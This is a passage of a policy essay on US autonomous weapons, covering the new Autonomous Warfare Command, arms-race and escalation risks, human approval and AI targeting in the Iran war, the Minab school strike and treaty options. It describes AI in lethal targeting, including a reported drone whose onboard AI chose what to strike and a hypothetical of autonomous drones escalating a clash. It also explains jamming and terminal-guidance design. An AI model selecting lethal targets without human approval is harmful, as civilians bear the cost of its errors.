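On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. He said the lesson of Ukraine was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that armed forces need a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Grieco had made a similar point to The Cipher Brief, although nothing suggests that he got it from her.

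*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, by Vincent, describes a memo of 30 November that set deadlines of 7 January for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems in quantity and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention who or what selects targets.

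Grieco does not seem to have commented publicly on the command or the 2027 request. Her earlier point about doctrine has other supporters. In May 2026, a Small Wars Journal headline summarized retired general David Petraeus's view that a $55 billion investment in drones would not produce a fighting force without doctrine. The memo's order to create career fields in robotics may help by keeping people in the job long enough to write that doctrine.

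### Whether a race makes war more likely

Grieco argues for faster adoption partly on the grounds of deterrence. She told The Cipher Brief that new technology should present Russia or China with such a difficult problem that neither would want to start a war it was likely to lose. SCSP, a think tank focused on technological competition, warned in its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* of a near-term war of aggression in the Indo-Pacific and of a China that could outmatch American forces. If Chinese leaders thought American weapons were out of date, an invasion of Taiwan would look less risky to them.

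Critics of an arms race worry that each side's fear of the other will lead both to cut testing. If American officials expect China to field autonomous weapons next year, they may accept a poorly tested one this year, and Chinese officials may respond by cutting their own testing. Replicator gives some support to the concern about haste, since a two-year deadline aimed at China led the Pentagon to choose some systems that did not yet work. However, the known result was delay rather than an accident in battle.

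Critics also argue that leaders will find it easier to go to war if they can risk machines instead of soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical study in the Texas National Security Review, argues that existential wars between technological equals escalate until only large numbers of people can settle them, and that new weapons have always encouraged illusions of control. If so, leaders who expect few casualties might start a war with another major power and discover their mistake too late.

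Part of Bremer and Grieco's argument supports the critics. They wrote that rapid change is now "merely the price of keeping up". Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, discusses a similar idea as the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If neither side can gain a lasting lead, both may spend more and test less without gaining an advantage. But a country that slows down alone falls behind, so the Red Queen effect is a better argument for an agreement between rivals than for a unilateral slowdown. Bremer expected adversaries to respond to any American change and concluded that the United States must adapt continuously. Neither the essay nor the published interview addresses whether faster American buying would make China speed up as well.

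Hicks and Sherman recount that Chinese state television ran a segment on the Pentagon's plan "against China" within days of Replicator's launch, and a half-hour programme about the "conspiracy" a year later. Other Chinese commentary dismissed the plan as a fantasy. Propaganda is weak evidence of how Chinese planners responded. Hicks had wanted Beijing to notice because she thought announcing the plan would help deter an attack, but the announcement could also alarm China.

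Air denial might make this less dangerous. Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The dilemma is milder when weapons are much better for defence than for attack. Short-range drones and anti-aircraft guns on Taiwan could wreck an invasion fleet, but they could not seize a Chinese port. China could respond with similar defences, and neither side would be any closer to conquering the other.

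The reassurance weakens as range increases. Grieco's point about the Pacific means that many American drones would have to fly long distances, and a drone that can reach the Taiwan Strait from a distant base might also reach an airfield on the Chinese mainland. Chinese planners would have to judge it by its range and payload, whatever Washington said it was for. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed that a state can use air denial to pressure others. Since Beijing claims Taiwan, it may regard even a purely defensive force there as a threat to its aims.

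A defensive advantage can also give the other side a reason to strike first. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) argues that battlefields where sensors can detect almost everything favour the defender but raise the risk of pre-emption. If thousands of drones were stored in a few known warehouses on Taiwan, China would have a strong incentive to destroy them before their crews could disperse them. Dispersing them in peacetime would reduce that incentive but would also mean trusting many more junior officers with weapons that could start a war.

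## Human approval, AI targeting and escalation

Grieco's most direct published remark on human control seems to be one sentence in the February 2025 New York Times essay. Bremer and Grieco wrote that Ukraine's AI-enabled drones could identify targets and, "after human approval", attack them autonomously. They offered this as an example of how quickly drones were improving. They did not say why Ukraine kept the approval step or whether the United States should require one.

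Beyond that sentence, Grieco does not seem to have taken a public position on AI targeting, the pace of machine-aided decisions, escalation between autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or a treaty on autonomous weapons. Her public work in 2026 was mostly about the air war with Iran. In April she and Bremer called for automation mainly in support missions such as refuelling, where nobody has to approve an attack. In May she discussed drones and American vulnerabilities in *All About Air Power* (2026), an Institute for Global Affairs podcast episode. Her July article with Bremer in Breaking Defense covered strategy and procurement.

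### What the operator approves

The essay gives only the order of events. In a typical drone of this kind, a camera sends video to the operator while software looks for shapes it has learned to recognise. The software marks a possible target, such as a truck, on the screen. The operator decides whether it is a military truck and whether to attack it, then confirms. The software then tracks the truck and steers the drone to keep it in the centre of the picture until the drone hits. There is a human in the loop because a person has approved the target, even though the final attack is automatic.

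Jamming is the main reason to put that last stage on the drone. A radio signal weakens with roughly the square of distance. If an operator is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the jammer's signal is about 100 times stronger than the operator's when it reaches the drone. Jammers usually protect whatever the drone is attacking, so the operator tends to lose control near the target, where steering matters most.

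Satellite navigation can also be jammed, which Koetsier gives in *Drones, robots, & AI* as a reason for drones to carry their own intelligence or navigate by camera. But the same summary mentions laser links and directional radio, which could keep a person connected. Jamming is a good argument for onboard guidance, but it doesn't show that a machine has to choose the target.

Suppose the operator approves the truck from two kilometres away, the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, and the link fails immediately. The drone will take 72 seconds to arrive. It will still chase the approved truck, but the operator can no longer respond to anything that happens on the way. If a bus pulls up beside the truck, the operator can't call off the attack and may never see the bus.

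The drone might also lose sight of the truck behind a building. Depending on its software, it could then ditch in a field, or resume the chase when a similar truck, possibly the wrong one, comes out on the other side. It could also start looking for any other military vehicle. The phrase "after human approval" covers all of these designs, even though the last is an autonomous weapon because nobody approved the new target.

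A drone can also be launched without an approved target. *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting on a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Its operators had reportedly programmed it to fly to the area, where its onboard AI selected what to attack. This account comes from Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage. They found an Nvidia chip powerful enough for this, but the chip alone doesn't prove that the AI selected the target.

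Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Rudaw that no country had publicly demonstrated fully autonomous lethal decisions. His statement is compatible with the Zaporizhzhia report, since Russia would have little reason to announce such a strike.

### More targets and less time for each

Most of the argument about AI in the war with Iran has concerned software that recommends targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude became part of the Maven system in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders can ask the combined system to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations. According to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026), AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

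*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that the new element was the scale and pace of the strikes, since the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

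Both of Cooper's statements can be true while the human decision becomes weaker. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably approved many of them before the war, and several teams could work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But if the software produces five times as many targets for the same number of reviewers, each target gets a fifth of the attention.

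The effect on mistakes depends on how good the software is. The table uses made-up numbers for three ways of working:

| | Targets proposed per day | Proposals that are wrong | Errors reviewers catch | Wrong strikes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow review | 200 | 5% | 80% | 2 |
| Fast review, same accuracy | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| Fast review, better software | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 6 |

If the software becomes no more accurate, five times as many targets lead to fifteen times as many wrong strikes, because reviewers also miss more of the errors. With the better software in the last row, only about 0.6 per cent of strikes are wrong, compared with about 1 per cent under slow review. Targeting is then more accurate, but the military still hits three times as many wrong places every day.

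Reviewers may also catch fewer errors because they trust the software, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer who sees a building ranked near the top of a list can approve it with a click, but rejecting it takes time and usually requires a reason. The officer also spends little time on whatever the software left off the list. Approval is a real check only if the officer has information that the software did not use, such as a newer photograph or a call to someone who knows the area.

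A high confidence score from the software may not help. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting model trained in one setting can produce confident but wrong results in another, with no sign that anything has changed. Enemies can also cause such failures by feeding the system misleading data. ARI campaigns for tighter limits, but the technical point is not controversial, and Chatham House makes much the same one about faulty or unfamiliar data.

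In principle, faster software could give people more time to think. If a computer sorts satellite images overnight, an analyst can spend the morning on the doubtful cases. But Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the faster tempo puts commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Whether AI weakens human judgment therefore depends partly on how commanders use the time it saves.

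### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards base. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, and the United States later said it was investigating. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reported that the weapon was apparently an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Planners normally give a Tomahawk its target before launch, so the main question is how the school became a target.

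The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list. The New York Times reported that military investigators, whose inquiry is continuing, blamed human error. According to the Times, coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency did not reflect that the building was no longer part of the base.

AI is alleged to have played a part in the strike. Cooper confirmed that the campaign used AI tools but did not say that any had handled this target. People on social media suspected AI largely because software had helped draw up the first day's target list so quickly. Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether AI had been involved. According to Chatham House, nobody had confirmed it either way as of 27 March.

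Out-of-date records can cause a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed faulty maps and an outdated database. But the reported explanation for Minab does not rule out AI. If targeting software used the same old record, it would have treated the school as part of the base, and an officer who checked the software's list against that record would have found no discrepancy. AI could have made the mistake harder to catch in this way, but none of this reporting shows that it did.

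For the same reason, human approval would not necessarily have saved the school. If the reported explanation is right, somebody needed to compare the coordinates with a recent image and notice that children were using the building. Requiring a person to approve each strike doesn't ensure that anyone does this.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude's use in the war overlapped with the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. By 3 March President Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, according to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026). Georgia Tech reported that the military had nevertheless used Claude in Iran and in its operations in Venezuela.

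In Iran, AI was reportedly used to rank targets for people to approve, which a limit on fully autonomous weapons would not cover. In their October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that it was not yet clear what large language models would add to autonomous weapons. A drone's computer needs to do a few narrow things reliably, and a general-purpose model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works.

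If they are right, the dispute over weapons was mainly about a future use, and the more immediate risks of target lists received less attention. The limit may still be worth arguing over in advance, because a military will be less willing to accept one once it depends on the weapon.

### Whether autonomous weapons would escalate a crisis

The retired general David Petraeus and a co-author, Flanagan, have warned that opposing autonomous systems could respond to each other before people understand what is happening. In a hypothetical case, American and Chinese drones are patrolling the Taiwan Strait when a Chinese drone turns sharply to avoid a collision. An American drone classifies the turn as an attack and fires. The other Chinese drones are set to strike whatever launched the attacking drone, in this case a ship with 300 sailors aboard. All this could take two minutes. Each side may have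 tested its own software carefully, but neither could have tested it against the other's.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and vice president of the think tank CNAS, argued in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez that competition for speed will eventually push people out of the loop and that war may become too fast for human thought. But he expected the change to take decades and noted that people still steer most drones remotely. He was also deeply worried about putting AI into nuclear systems, where a mistaken response could be far worse than a sunken ship.

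Research on remotely piloted drones is more reassuring. *Remote Controlled Restraint*, a doctoral dissertation (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), examined the common fear that states will use force more often if their weapons keep soldiers out of danger. The research supports this fear in part, because leaders are more willing to start a confrontation when no pilot is at risk. Once a crisis has begun, however, the clashes need not escalate, because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew and the public has less desire for revenge. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

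Lin-Greenberg's finding concerns remotely controlled drones, whereas Petraeus and Flanagan worry about weapons that act without waiting for people. The two views are compatible. Losing an autonomous drone would also leave no dead pilot, so one reason for restraint would remain. But Trump had hours to reconsider in 2019, and a leader can't call off retaliation that software has already carried out. The absence of a pilot also doesn't help when the drone's target is a crewed ship, as when Iran attacked tankers near the Strait of Hormuz.

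Writing about counterterrorism, Grieco and Hutto say in an abstract reproduced by the Atlantic Council that drones make threats and assurances harder to convey. Unclear signals could also be dangerous in a crisis between two states, but it would be a mistake to treat the abstract as Grieco's view on how autonomous weapons would affect a crisis with China.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judged that the United States was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which it considered China's most likely strategy. It expected senior officials to limit these weapons because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are hard to understand. It also thought that the weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready. However, restraint may be easier in a slow blockade than in an invasion, where commanders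 could lose their radio links and ships within hours.

### A treaty, regulation by degree, or faster fielding

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules but did not commit to a treaty, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. There was also no agreed definition of these weapons in October, when Horowitz and Kahn noted that negotiators had only recently agreed on how to characterise them, which is looser than a definition.

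Supporters of a treaty want either a ban or a binding requirement for "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person understands the weapon and the target well enough to make a real decision, and can make it in time. A human in the loop isn't enough, because an officer who clicks through a list of targets at 86 seconds each is in the loop but may have little control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful control within the American system and asks how a constitutional government can supervise opaque algorithms inside a secretive institution. Secrecy is also a problem for a treaty, because inspectors can't easily tell from a drone's hardware whether its software requires human approval.

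Horowitz and Kahn prefer to regulate weapons by how autonomous they are. In their view, asking whether a weapon is autonomous leads people to group a cruise missile that flies without GPS with a robot that decides whom to kill. They point out that the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's close-in guns, both fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. A simple ban might cover these systems along with the weapons that campaigners fear.

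Their approach would allow strict rules for a drone that searches for targets over a city for hours and lighter ones for a gun that only shoots down missiles. Such rules would be harder to write and enforce, because someone has to classify each weapon and a software update can change its classification. Horowitz and Kahn are also wary of too much detail in law, and criticised the Senate's draft defence bill for dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation".

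Other officials and analysts want to field the weapons faster under existing law. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use. They argue that a new treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. Critics object that existing law assumes a person will make these judgments. Chatham House reported concerns that AI leaves less room for human judgment, and suggested that militaries write their own rules for its use because a binding international framework was unlikely soon.

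Rules between likely opponents may be easier to reach than a global treaty. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. For instance, an agreement to keep autonomous weapons a certain distance from each other's crewed ships would address the imagined clash in the Taiwan Strait without requiring the two countries to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons.

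Grieco's writing on procurement fits most easily with faster fielding, since she and Bremer want the Pentagon to test and buy new systems much sooner. But they do not argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Her work is also compatible with regulation by degree, since nothing she has published requires the same rules for an uncrewed tanker, a drone that flies itself to a waiting point, and a swarm that picks its own targets.

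Her writing is also compatible with much of what treaty supporters want. A binding rule that a person must approve each target would still allow large numbers of cheap drones, automated flight and the Ukrainian drones that she and Bremer described in 2025. It would rule out a swarm that loses contact with its operators and then finds and attacks a target by itself, as China's reportedly did in its 2023 test. Grieco and Bremer expected such swarms to appear soon, but that does not mean they wanted the United States to have them. In her published work, Grieco does not address whether international rules should be binding or how much human control they should require.
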